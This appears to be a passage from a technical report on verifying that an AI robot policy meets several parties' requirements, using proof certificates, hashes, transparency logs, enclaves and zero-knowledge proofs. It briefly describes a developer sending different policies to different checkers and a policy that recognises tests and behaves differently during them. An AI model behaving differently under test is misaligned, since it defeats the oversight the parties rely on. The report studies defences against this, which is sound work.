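SAT solvers share lemmas in the same way when they answer a series of related queries, reusing clauses learned from earlier ones. An ordinary proof of unsatisfiability doesn't fit this setting because it shows that the formula as a whole has no solution. In a series, the formula usually has solutions, but none that satisfy the extra assumptions of one particular query.

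*Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a log format that certifies each answer separately. After every "unsatisfiable" answer, the log lists the assumptions that cannot all be true and the numbers of the clauses that show it. In the paper's small example, the first query is whether variables v₁ and v₂ can both be true. They cannot, and the log records a derivation of the clause "not v₁ or not v₂". The next query adds clauses that force v₁ and v₂ to be equal, and it has a solution in which both are false. The last query also requires that v₁ or v₂ is true. This makes it unsatisfiable, and the proof cites the clause from the first query instead of deriving it again.

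The robot's certificates fit this pattern. L(*s*) ∧ Step(*s*, *t*) appears in both the query about steps out of L and the customer's query about V, so one log could hold the shared clauses, with the rest of each query supplied as assumptions.

Sharing adds little overhead in this format. The researchers checked whether each of 300 hardware models could reach a bad state within 1 step, then 2, and so on up to 1,000. Solving with reuse and checking every answer was faster than solving each query from scratch without checks. In another test, on arithmetic problems with a limit of five minutes each, the solver finished 1,671 problems without proofs and 1,650 when a checker verified its log as it ran. Adding hints to the format made the logs larger, but the checker processed them much faster.

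A party can give the checker its own record of the queries, and the checker then confirms that the log answers the same ones. Without that record, the party has to trust that the prover logged the right questions. Reading the log in order also rules out circular support, because each step can use only clauses that the checker has already accepted. The format does not yet support extracting only the part that one party needs. Fazekas and colleagues leave this to future work and note that it will require an additional check for cycles.

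*Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many solvers that exchange clauses as they run, including solvers that work under different assumptions or on related problems. On up to 1,216 processor cores, checking added less than 33% to the running time on average. This setting is closer to a group of parties with different requirements, but one user still owns all the solvers, and no one has a motive to make a solver pass on a false clause.

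### Verdicts with conditions

A prover might send the customer a valid proof that assumes lemma B, without a proof of B. If the checker can only accept or reject, accepting would mislead the customer, and rejecting would hide the fact that only the proof of B is missing.

The SMT checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* have three verdicts. A query is *certified* if every step in the cone passes and every assumption in the cone is part of the query. It is *certified-relative* if the steps pass but the proof uses an assumption that the query doesn't contain. The checker then lists the assumptions, and the result never counts as certified. Any other query is *not certified*. When the solver can't justify a step, it leaves a marked hole that always fails the check, so a query whose proof needs that step is not certified.

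For the parties, the useful part is the list of assumptions. If a certificate says "certified relative to B," the customer can request a proof of B, find out whether another party has one, or decide that it already believes B for other reasons.

Philipp's project also attaches a *trust manifest* to each piece of software. The manifest lists everything that nobody has proved, such as a skipped proof or a program that reads files, and gives a reason for each item. A separate tool compares the manifest with the code and stops if it finds a skipped proof that isn't listed. Nobody outside the project signs the manifests yet, so a reader has to trust that the right one accompanies the software.

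A party to an AI policy needs a similar list for its dependencies. The customer's could look like this:

| Question | Customer's answer |
|---|---|
| Which lemmas does the proof use? | B (the battery is never empty) and L (the exact battery level in each cell) |
| Does it assume any lemma without a proof? | No |
| Does it assume another party's requirement? | No |
| Which parts of the model does it use? | Movement, battery use and charging, but not the chance of a bump |
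| Who else relies on the same lemmas? | The resident |
| Who checked the lemmas, and with which program? | The customer, with its own checker |

The customer's checker should compute the first four answers from the certificate itself, because a list written by the prover would be one more thing to trust. The lemmas should also appear in plain words so that the customer can judge them.

### When the model changes

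Suppose the developer replaces the 8-unit battery with a cheaper one that holds 6. The robot now reaches the customer with 2 units left and runs out of charge in cell 2 on its way back. L fails immediately, because the robot starts with 6 units and L requires 8.

| Change | Resident | Customer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery holds 6 units | Certificate fails, requirement false | Certificate fails, requirement false | Certificate still valid |
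| Battery holds 10 units | Certificate fails, requirement true | Certificate fails, requirement true | Certificate still valid |
| Chance of a bump rises to 3% per crossing | Certificate still valid | Certificate still valid | Certificate fails, requirement false |

The insurer's value vector doesn't depend on the battery, so it is still valid. The robot crosses the doorway once each way before it stops, so its chance of a bump is the same as before.

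With the 6-unit battery, the resident's and the customer's own queries still pass, because no state in L is forbidden and V still falls on every step from a state in L that makes no delivery. Only the proof of L fails. If both parties had relied on a shared checker for L and repeated only their own parts after the change, both would have accepted a robot that stops in cell 2 on its first trip.

After a change, a party therefore has to repeat every query that depends on the changed part of the model, directly or through its dependencies. A new battery changes the starting state and the docking step, which affects both queries for L and the customer's query about V. The resident's check that L contains no forbidden state does not depend on either, so its result remains valid.

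A stronger battery also breaks the certificates, even though it makes the robot safer. L specifies an exact battery level, and a robot that leaves the dock with 10 units doesn't match it. The looser "is at least" lemma passes all its checks with 10 units, so both parties' certificates would remain valid after the upgrade if they rested on it. Provers who expect the system to change should therefore prefer the weakest lemma that still proves the requirements.

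The same problem arises with the clauses that solvers learn. *Tarmo* (2009), a framework for running bounded model checking on several processors in parallel, relies on learned clauses staying valid as long as clauses are only added to the problem. If the user removes a clause, some of the learned ones may no longer follow. Fitting a new battery is like removing a clause, because it replaces an old rule of the model. If a change forbids some of the robot's moves and allows no new ones, it only adds a restriction, so every "never" certificate stays valid.

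### When everyone accepts a wrong lemma

When several certificates rest on the same lemma, a fault in its proof can make all the parties wrong at once, though sharing the lemma doesn't make any single party more likely to be wrong. Suppose each proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty and getting past the checker, and that faults in different proofs are independent.

| | At least one party misled | All three parties misled |
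|---|---|---|
| Three separate proofs | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| One shared lemma, same checker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out each party's own part. With a shared lemma, fewer faults occur overall, but when one does, no party has a failed check that might alert the others. In the robot example, the resident and the customer would both learn of the error when the robot stopped in the corridor.

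This risk is real because bugs have been found in widely used tools. If every party ran drat-trim, a formula that triggers its number-reading bug would get past all of them. Using different checkers reduces the risk only to the extent that they were written independently. In Philipp's project, the agents that wrote the faster checkers read the formal definitions behind the slower ones, so a mistake in those definitions could affect both.

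Combining two programs can also create a flaw that neither has alone. One of Philipp's reviewers wrote a file containing an unusual name, which two programs split into words differently. One program confirmed that the query matched the original code, while the other certified what was in effect a different query, so a false claim passed as fully verified. The same could happen if the resident's checker proved L and the customer's checker read L differently before using it. The project changed the first program to follow the other's rules for splitting names, and the two then agreed on two million random or altered inputs.

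A shared file also has an advantage over separate lemmas, provided that the parties use different checkers. If twelve parties each check the same lemma with their own software, an invalid proof gets past all of them only if every checker wrongly accepts it. A party that rejects a shared lemma should tell everyone whose certificate depends on it, and they should treat the lemma as unproved until someone has explained the disagreement.

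## How do parties know they checked the same policy and model?

Suppose the robot can again choose between the doorway and the detour. As shown earlier, no policy can keep both 99% of trips free of bumps for the insurer and 90% on time for the customer. A dishonest developer can still give each party a valid certificate by sending them different policies. The insurer gets a policy that always takes the detour, which never causes a bump, and the customer gets one that always takes the doorway, which is never late. Both checkers correctly accept, and the developer can then install whichever policy it prefers.

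The developer could play the same trick with the model, giving the resident one with the 8-unit battery and the insurer one with a wider doorway, although no real robot and corridor combine the two. Separate certificates must concern the same policy and the same model to prove together that all requirements hold.

### A fingerprint for each file

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size. If one letter of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes, even over the phone, and assume they have the same file if the hashes match.

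| What the parties record | Who compares it | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the policy | Every party | Each party approves a different robot. |
| Hash of the model | Every party | Each party approves the robot in a different corridor. |
| Hash of a party's requirement | That party | The certificate proves an older or weaker requirement. |
| Version of the file format | Every party | Two checkers read the same file differently. |

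Each party has to calculate the hashes itself from the copies of the policy and model that its checker reads, because a hash supplied by the developer may not match those copies.

Files that mean the same thing can have different hashes, for example if one contains an extra space. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes recording two hashes for each grant application, one of the original file and one of a cleaned version without hidden text or invisible characters. The parties could do the same for policy and model files, but they would have to trust the cleaning program or each run their own.

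### Why a public log helps

Three parties can phone each other to compare hashes, but that doesn't work for a thousand customers. The developer could publish the hashes on its website, but a website can serve different pages to different visitors, which is called a *split view*. Parties could then have checked different policies or models without knowing it.

Certificate Transparency is a working precedent. Its certificates are files that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, not proofs. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created a false certificate for Google's sites. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, in which issuers enter every certificate in public logs so that website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Chrome and Safari now reject new website certificates without evidence of logging.

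These logs use a *Merkle tree*. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, is left. Any change to an entry changes the root. To prove that a log with a million entries contains the robot's record, the operator sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The party combines them with the hash of its own record and checks that the result equals the root. A similar proof shows that today's log consists of yesterday's log plus new entries, so the operator can't secretly delete or rewrite anything.

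The operator could still keep two trees and show one to the insurer and the other to the customer. Each party would see a consistent log, but the roots would differ, so the parties could detect the deception by comparing one string, the root. Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers and monitors to exchange roots, which they called gossip. In practice, browsers rely more on requiring each certificate to appear in several logs run by different operators. The parties to a policy could compare roots and also require entries in several logs.

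Even with a log, the developer can publish two records for the same robot. So each record should contain the robot's serial number, and somebody has to search the log for other records with that number. Some will be legitimate, because every update to the policy needs a new record. Parties that find a record of an update have to check their certificates again.

### From the file to the running robot

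The log shows that everyone checked the same policy, but the developer could still install a different one. *Remote attestation* can detect this. When a computer starts, a secure chip calculates a hash of the software the computer loads. A party sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old report. The party then verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the log.

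*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets users check that the language model answering them is the one that was audited. It uses trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer that even its operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The auditor uploads an encrypted test and the developer uploads the encrypted language model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a log, together with hashes of the language model, the test code and the test data. A user can later question an enclave that loads the language model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the language model and its score.

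The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

According to the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that is the figure for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the enclave's cost to about 5 times. Most of the cost comes from running a language model on slow hardware, so the cost would matter much less for a small robot policy.

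An attested benchmark score is weaker than a certificate because a policy can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The software in Volkswagen's cars did this in emissions tests, as the 2015 scandal revealed. Comparing hashes would not have exposed it, because the same software ran in the test and on the road. A certificate covers every state in the model, so a policy that recognises tests must meet the requirement both during and outside them, provided that the model includes both situations. The enclave could run a checker instead of a benchmark and publish which policy, model and requirement the checker accepted. The parties could then rely on the check even if the developer doesn't let them see the policy.

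In return, they have to trust more:

- the company that made the chip and holds its signing keys, which for the prototype is Amazon
- the firmware and the enclave's software, which somebody should rebuild from the source code
- the chip's resistance to attacks, of which researchers have already demonstrated several kinds.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on chips from several companies, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but secrets easier to steal, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak the policy.

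How much this matters depends on the parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rival states, which may suspect each other's chip suppliers. It concludes that states could probably get around chip-based verification until researchers solve several technical problems. A resident and a delivery company may both trust the same chip manufacturer. Attestation also covers only the software, so a robot with the right policy but a faulty battery gauge would pass.

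### Keeping the policy secret

A developer may refuse to publish its policy because competitors would copy it, and the insurer may not want competitors to know its limit. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short file. If everyone knows that the insurer's requirement has the form "at most N%", anyone can hash the hundred versions from 1% to 100% and see which one matches the hash in the log.

A *commitment* is a value computed from a file and a long random number. Because of the random number, the commitment reveals nothing about the file, and whoever made it can't later pass off a different file as the original. The developer can therefore publish a commitment to its policy, and the parties can confirm that they all received the same commitment without seeing the policy. They then need evidence that the hidden policy meets their requirements.

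A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a party that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In the protocol with two shuffled networks, described earlier, the party picks the network itself, so it already knows the right answer, but 20 correct answers from the prover still convince it. Formally, a protocol is zero-knowledge if the party could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. In the simple version, a party could break the rules by sending a network of unknown origin, and it would then learn something new from the answer. Practical protocols have to prevent this.

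*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to SAT queries. Its protocol, ZKUNSAT, turns each clause of a resolution proof into a polynomial whose zeros are the numbers assigned to the parts of the clause. If x is numbered 2 and "not y" is numbered 5, the clause "x or not y" becomes (X − 2)(X − 5). The prover commits to all the polynomials, then shows for each step of the proof that an equation holds between the new clause and two earlier ones, without revealing which two. Finally, it shows that the last clause is empty. The party learns only that the proof is valid, how many steps it has and how long its longest clause is.

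However, the formula stays public. The resident's queries contain lemma L and the robot's step condition, which includes the policy, so ZKUNSAT would protect a company's secret SAT solver but not a developer's secret policy.

The protocol also needs a lot of memory, because the prover has to store a commitment for the result of every step. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, store only one result for every 16 steps. A chain of 40 steps becomes three chains of 16, and the prover fills the leftover steps by combining a clause with itself, which leaves the clause unchanged. All chains have the same length, so their lengths reveal nothing about the proof. The prover has to choose the chain length of 16 before it sees the proof, because a length chosen to suit the proof would reveal information about it.

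With a limit of 32 GB of memory and about seven hours per proof, the original protocol certified 220 of 510 proofs and the new version certified 357. The new version ran out of memory on most of the remaining 153. The formulas came from a 2002 competition, because the protocol would have failed even more often on the larger ones in recent competitions. Ordinary checkers, by comparison, can handle proofs of several gigabytes.

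ZKUNSAT is also interactive, so the prover must repeat the whole exchange for each party. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention a non-interactive alternative, ZK-ProVer, which produces a file that anyone can check quickly but needed about ten times as much memory in some tests. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends the method to formulas with "for all" and "there exists", and *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) applies it to hardware circuits, using resolution proofs to certify them.

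### Certificates for a hidden system

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the parties need. The developer commits to the system and keeps its starting states and steps secret. The requirement and a ranking function are public. The ranking function also serves as an invariant because it gives an infinite rank to every state outside the invariant.

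For small systems, the party and the prover each list every start and every step that would violate the certificate. The robot has 72 states, so there are 72 × 72 = 5,184 conceivable steps, of which only 72 are real. The customer's list includes, for example, a step in which the robot stays in cell 2 without getting closer to a delivery. The prover has committed to a polynomial that equals 1 at every real step and 0 at every other step. It then proves that the polynomial is 0 at every step on the list, so the robot can't take any of them. This proof is two elements of a mathematical group, typically about 100 bytes, whatever the size of the system. The party also needs the ranking function, which can be much larger.

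Larger systems need a second method, which works only for systems made of rules with linear conditions on whole numbers. Each condition on the ranking function becomes a claim that certain linear inequalities have no common solution. By Farkas' lemma, the prover can show this with a list of multipliers, as in the neural network proofs described earlier. Here, though, the prover commits to the multipliers instead of revealing them.

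Berrang and colleagues tested both methods on "eventually" requirements, with a limit of two hours on a machine with 32 processor cores.

| System | States | List: making it | List: proving | List: checking | Multipliers: proving | Multipliers: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a network connection | About 770 | 57 s | 6 s | 0.6 s | 1 min | 10 s |
| Requesting a network address | About 3,600 | 31 min | 1 min | 38 s | 25 min | 3 min |
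| The same, with longer waits | About 2 million | Too slow | – | – | 25 min | 3 min |
| Scheduling four processes | About 320 | 1 min | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 68 min | 8 min |

The checking times for the list method understate the work for a party that trusts nobody, because that party has to make the list itself. The multiplier method's checking time depends on the number of rules, not the number of states, so longer waits don't change it. Both methods are far slower than ordinary checkers, but a few minutes is acceptable for a check that a party runs once per update.

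Four limitations matter for the parties.

1. The public ranking function can give away the secret. The customer's function V falls only if the robot drives straight to the customer and straight back, so anyone who reads V can work out the route. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose a ranking function that doesn't reveal too much, and they call a systematic solution an open problem.
2. The method hides the whole system and not only the policy. A developer could commit to a robot whose battery never runs down, and the proof would pass. The parties would need a further proof that the hidden system combines a public model of the corridor with the committed policy.
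3. The list method depends on a *trusted setup*. Somebody has to calculate public numbers from a secret number and then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could prove false claims. Many people can do this together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. A party that takes part and deletes its own share doesn't have to trust the others.
4. Probability bounds are future work, so the resident and the customer could each receive such a proof, but the insurer could not.

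The proofs also rest on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, in this case problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

The insurer can hide its limit from the other parties by putting only a commitment to its requirement in the log. The developer still has to know the limit to prove that the policy meets it. If the insurer wants to hide the limit from the developer too, the two could use secure multi-party computation, which lets people compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Berrang and colleagues cite earlier work that applied this to model checking.

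### A certificate for each customer

*FairProof* (Yadav et al., 2024) is the closest system so far to personal certificates. A company, such as a bank, uses a secret neural network to make decisions about its customers. Each customer receives the decision together with a certificate of its fairness. The company commits to the network's weights, so customers can confirm that it used the same network for all of them.

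The certificate concerns *local individual fairness*. Roughly, this means that the decision would be the same for anyone sufficiently similar to the customer, even if they differed in an attribute such as sex or race. The system calculates how different another person could be before the decision might change. It builds on GeoCert, an algorithm that starts from the customer's data and explores the surrounding regions, within each of which no neuron switches on or off. The customer then receives a zero-knowledge proof that "for your data x, the network's answer is y, and its fairness is at least ε".

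Yadav and colleagues report that this is practical for small neural networks and for data in tables, such as credit records. Their experiments give little evidence about language models. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that a dishonest company can forge the reference dataset that other systems use to measure fairness between groups. FairProof avoids this attack because it doesn't need a reference dataset. The paper also notes that FairProof produces certificates only when customers ask for decisions, so it guarantees nothing before the company starts using the network.

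FairProof's customers also have an easier task than the robot's three parties. The customers all have the same kind of requirement, and each certificate covers one person's data, whereas the resident's certificate must cover every state the robot can reach. Certificates about a neural network's behaviour over a wider range of inputs would help, and *Certified but Private* (2026) is about zero-knowledge proofs of such guarantees.

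### Proofs for auditors and for single actions

Much recent work on zero-knowledge auditing is about proving that a computation took place as claimed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that lets a company prove, for example, that an approved AI model produced a particular answer from approved data. The auditor doesn't see the model but has to trust the cryptography and the process that approved the model and the data. The proof shows which model gave the answer, but not that this answer or any future one meets a requirement.

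Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are worth the computation when an auditor occasionally asks for evidence. For systems that answer questions continuously, other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. IMMACULATE proves only a random sample of the answers, so the auditor gets a statistical guarantee. Priveri mixes in test inputs at random positions and assumes that the computers involved do not collude. For language models with tens of billions of parameters, Bicakci considers zero-knowledge proofs still too computationally demanding for routine use and recommends enclaves instead.

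Gabbay proposes cryptographic certificates for single actions, which could also use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the private data behind an action. A compiler translates the rule into equations, and the proof shows that some hidden data exists for which the action satisfies them. The receiver therefore has to trust the compiler, as well as whoever generated the proof system's parameters. Gabbay has not yet measured the computing resources the proofs would require.

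His format also lets two receivers tell whether they enforced the same rule by comparing identifiers in their certificates. Each certificate contains the proof, the action, the public data needed for checking, and identifiers for the rule, the compiler version, the approved checking key and the proof system's parameters. If the compiler version differs, the receivers may have enforced different rules even if the wording was identical.

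## What is lost if a party does not check, and is one verifier then better?

A party that never runs its checker has only the certificate file and the developer's word. It loses nothing if the certificate is valid, but an invalid one exposes it to a fault that could easily be accidental. In the 2024 hardware competition, about 2% of the proofs of safety failed the check, although specialists had written the programs and wanted the proofs to pass.

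An old acceptance can also mislead a party. If the developer fits the 6-unit battery and the resident doesn't check again, the resident won't learn of the problem until the robot stops in the corridor.

There seem to be no measurements of how often parties check certificates about AI policies. The closest evidence comes from elections and finance, where each person can check one item that concerns only them.

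### How often people check

Estonia lets its citizens vote over the internet. *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021) recounts that in 2011 a student demonstrated malware that exploited voters' inability to verify their votes. Estonia first tried a phone app for verification in the 2013 local elections. According to slides published by the Council of Europe, voters verified 4,696 online votes, or 3.43%, which was above the goal of 2%.

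*I-voting*, by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that nearly 10% of online voters in the 2024 European Parliament election checked that their vote had reached the server. That was the highest rate so far, eleven years after the first trial of the check, and it is the latest official figure. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that more than 270,800 people voted online in the October 2025 local elections but does not give the share who checked.

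A person who looks at an item may still miss a fault. Many American voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot for the voter to review before a scanner counts it. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues held a mock election in Michigan with machines programmed to misprint voters' choices, to study whether the voters would notice.

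The University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020) reports that only 40% of participants checked the printout without a prompt, and 6.6% found the errors. If both figures describe the same voters, about one in six of those who checked found the errors. A sign above the scanner telling voters to verify their ballots did not help much.

Findings from real polling places are similar. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in which half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots. The other half looked at theirs, which had 18 contests, for an average of 3.9 seconds. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) considers ability and willingness separately and concludes that most voters can verify a printed ballot but most don't.

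A party with a certificate has an easier job than a voter in one respect, because a program does the comparing and the result doesn't depend on the party's attention. But the party still has to run the program and act on a rejection. The voting figures are therefore better evidence about whether people bother to check than about whether they would miss a fault.

### When a few checks protect everyone

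Low rates can be enough if a cheat has to tamper with many items. Suppose each person checks with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the cheat alters *m* items. The chance that nobody checks any of the altered items is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If malware changed 50 Estonian votes and 10% of voters checked theirs, the probability that all 50 changes would go undetected is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At the 2013 checking rate of 3.43%, it would be about 17%. Fifty votes are less than 0.02% of the online votes cast in October 2025, so even modest checking makes fraud on a useful scale very risky.

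For printed ballots, *q* should be the share of voters who discover an error (6.6%), not the share who look (40%). The chance that 50 altered ballots all go undetected is then about 3%, rather than practically zero.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges use the same principle in a proof of liabilities, which shows how much they owe their customers. The exchange publishes the root of a Merkle tree of its customers' balances, and each customer can check that the tree includes their own. An exchange that leaves out some customers appears to owe less than it does. *LPOR* (2026) calculates the chance of catching an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers.

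| Share of customers who check | Chance that at least one omitted customer finds out |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

The first two rates are for existing systems, in which customers have to run a cryptographic script. The other two are for a simpler check that people can do by reading a page. The researchers assumed all four rates rather than measuring them. The arithmetic therefore shows what would follow if a simpler check raised participation about fiftyfold, but it is not evidence that a simpler check would do so.

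The formula also assumes that the cheater can't predict who will check. An exchange that knows which customers haven't logged in for years could omit only those customers, and the true chance of detection would be much lower than the formula gives.

### Requirements that only one party has

A fraud against voters or depositors needs many victims to be worthwhile. A developer who wants to get around the insurer's requirement has to fool only the insurer, so *m* is 1 and the fraud goes undetected with probability 1 − *q*. If the insurer checked as rarely as Estonian voters do, that probability would be 90%.

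If the insurer does not check its certificate, the other parties' checks won't reveal a fault in it. Suppose the chance of a bump is really 3% per crossing, or about 5.9% per round trip, and the developer sends the insurer a faulty value vector that supposedly proves a 5% bound. However carefully the resident and the customer check their own certificates, both will correctly accept them, because neither certificate covers bumps.

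*A Model for Donation Verification* (2017) proves a similar result for charities. A collector publishes a list of donations that leaves out one donor, who gave a ninth of the money. Every other donor finds the right amount next to their own name, and nothing else on the list looks wrong, so the chance of catching the collector is at most the chance that the omitted donor checks.

Parties that share a lemma L protect each other a little, because either the resident or the customer could find out if L is false. If each independently has a 10% chance of checking, both would miss the error 81% of the time.

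These conclusions don't depend on how voters behave, so they apply to AI policies as well as to elections. The 10% rate may not apply to AI policies. An insurer has staff whose job is to examine risks, so it will probably check far more often than a voter. A resident who has never heard of an inductive invariant may well check less often, but we would need a trial to find out how much less.

Certificates have one advantage over ballots, because outsiders can check them too. A stranger who reads a voter's printout can't find an error, since only the voter knows whom she meant to vote for. But if the insurer's requirement isn't secret, the customer can run the insurer's check. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (2021) uses this idea in a version of its protocol that has no auditors. Each user proves that a hidden number stays below a limit. The other users each pick some of these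 proofs at random, check them and publish any that fail. The chance that no bad proof is caught shrinks towards zero as more users take part or each checks more proofs.

For example, suppose one of twelve parties has a faulty certificate and doesn't check it. If four of the others each check three of the other eleven certificates at random, they all miss the faulty one with probability (8/11)⁴, or about 28%. If nobody checked other parties' certificates, the fault would certainly go undetected.

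A rejected certificate is also better evidence than a voter's complaint. A voter who reports a wrong name on her printout can't prove that she didn't press the wrong button. A party can give the rejected file to anyone to recheck, and a public log can show that it is the file the developer sent. But only the insurer can notice that the requirement isn't what it meant, for example if the developer's formula uses 5% per crossing instead of 5% per trip.

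### The case for a single verifier

A central verifier doesn't forget to check, and it covers every party, including those with no money or interest. It also saves computing time by checking a shared lemma only once, as a previous section described, but it probably saves more of people's time. Suppose an expert needs three days to understand the model and half a day for each requirement. Using these invented numbers, the second row of the table shows how quickly the time required falls when several parties use the same expert.

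| Arrangement for 12 parties | Expert days | Parties misled if one expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each party hires its own expert | 12 × 3.5 = 42 | 1 |
| Three experts serve four parties each | 3 × 3 + 12 × 0.5 = 15 | 4 |
| One verifier serves everyone | 3 + 12 × 0.5 = 9 | 12 |

Elections also rely on central checks. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, considers how election administrators could audit the machines so that security would not depend on voters noticing a bad printout. In Estonia, certified auditors and observers monitor the online count. The procedure confirms that the electronic ballot box still has the right identification number, which changes if anyone alters even a space (ERR News, *Watch live at 7 p.m*, 2025). It also confirms that every vote has a timestamp from an outside company and comes from an eligible voter. This one procedure covered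 all 272,206 ballots, and no voter could have carried it out alone.

The auditors can't know what each voter intended, so Estonia needs both kinds of check. The same division would suit AI policies. An expert can confirm once for everyone that a proof is valid, while each party confirms that its own requirement has the right meaning.

Suppose a party checks its certificate with probability *q*, and a central verifier catches a faulty certificate with probability *v*, allowing for the chance that the verifier is dishonest. If the party's checker always works, relying on the verifier is better whenever *v* is greater than *q*. A party that checks 10% of the time is therefore better off with a verifier that catches half of all faults, but no verifier is better than the party's own checker if the party always checks. If the party and the verifier check independently, a fault escapes with probability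 (1 − q)(1 − v), which is 45% when *q* is 10% and *v* is 50%.

This comparison looks at one party at a time, so it leaves out the strongest argument for certificates. When a central verifier fails, it misleads every party at once. A developer who wants to cheat also knows whom to bribe or pressure. With certificates, the developer would have to guess which of twelve parties won't check, and one wrong guess would expose the fraud.

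Certificates also remove the need to agree on a verifier. After Estonia's 2025 local elections, a dispute arose over about 8,000 online votes that officials had annulled. ERR News' *Electoral office* reports that the State Electoral Office rejected claims that anyone could have manipulated these votes, and that coalition members of a parliamentary committee voted against discussing the audit system's weaknesses. The head of the office said undetected changes were impossible, whether the auditor checked by hand or automatically. He may well be right, but the public had to decide whether to believe him and the auditor.

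The office now plans to extend the audit software for the 2027 parliamentary election. Its head expects this to let anyone with enough IT knowledge confirm the count, using public source code and test data, without trusting the office or the auditor. Most voters lack that knowledge, but they could ask someone who has it.

### Checkers that the parties choose

Each party can appoint a *delegated checker*, such as a consumer group, a university or a consultant, to run the check on its behalf. The parties don't have to agree on one, and a few delegates can serve many parties, bringing the cost close to that of a central verifier.

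Delegates can also fail to check. If a consumer group accepts certificates without running the checker, its members are worse off than if they had known that nobody was checking. A popular delegate also brings back the single point of failure, because if eleven of the twelve parties choose the same one, it is effectively a central verifier. A party can test its delegate the same way it would test its own checker, by submitting a certificate that should fail.

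A delegate also needs full access to what it checks. *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting*, from ERR News, reports that Estonia's Supreme Court stopped a plan for voting by phone in the 2027 election. Google's and Apple's app stores would have distributed the voting app and could have changed its files. The court noted that only the election auditor could independently check whether an app matched its source code, and that the number of apps and the stores' restrictions limited even the auditor. It also held that when a state hands over a substantial part of a public function, it must set up oversight that matches the function's importance.

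The ruling concerns Estonian election law, so it is not evidence about how well delegates work. But a delegate checking a robot's policy would face the same practical problem. If the developer lets the delegate see the policy only on the developer's own computer, the delegate can't be sure that it checked the right file.

### Several independent checkers

The parties can also appoint several checkers and have each test a random selection of the certificates. *Flow* (2019), a design for a blockchain, divides a long computation into chunks and has many verifiers each choose a random share to recompute. If each verifier tests a fraction η of the chunks, the probability that *N* honest verifiers all miss a particular chunk is about (1 − η)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as *N* grows.

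Suppose there are twelve certificates and each checker tests three at random. With ten checkers, the probability that a particular certificate goes unchecked is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. But each certificate protects a different party, and the chance that at least one of the twelve goes unchecked is about 54%. With twenty checkers, who make 60 checks in total, that chance falls to just under 4%.

Four checkers with fixed lists could cover all twelve certificates with only 12 checks, but each certificate would get only one check and the developer would know which checker to bribe. A small group of parties would probably do better to have two or three checkers test every certificate. These checkers would be vulnerable if they shared software, so each should run a different program.

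### No release until every check has passed

None of these arrangements helps much if the robot is already in the corridor when a checker rejects a certificate. The parties could therefore agree that the developer may not install a policy until the checks are complete.

The two versions of this rule differ in what happens when a party reports nothing. Flow seals a block, making its result final, only if nobody has raised a correct challenge, so a faulty result can get through if no honest verifier checked the faulty chunk. The stricter version requires every party or its delegate to report that its own checker accepted. A missing report stops the release, so an unchecked requirement can't get through unnoticed.

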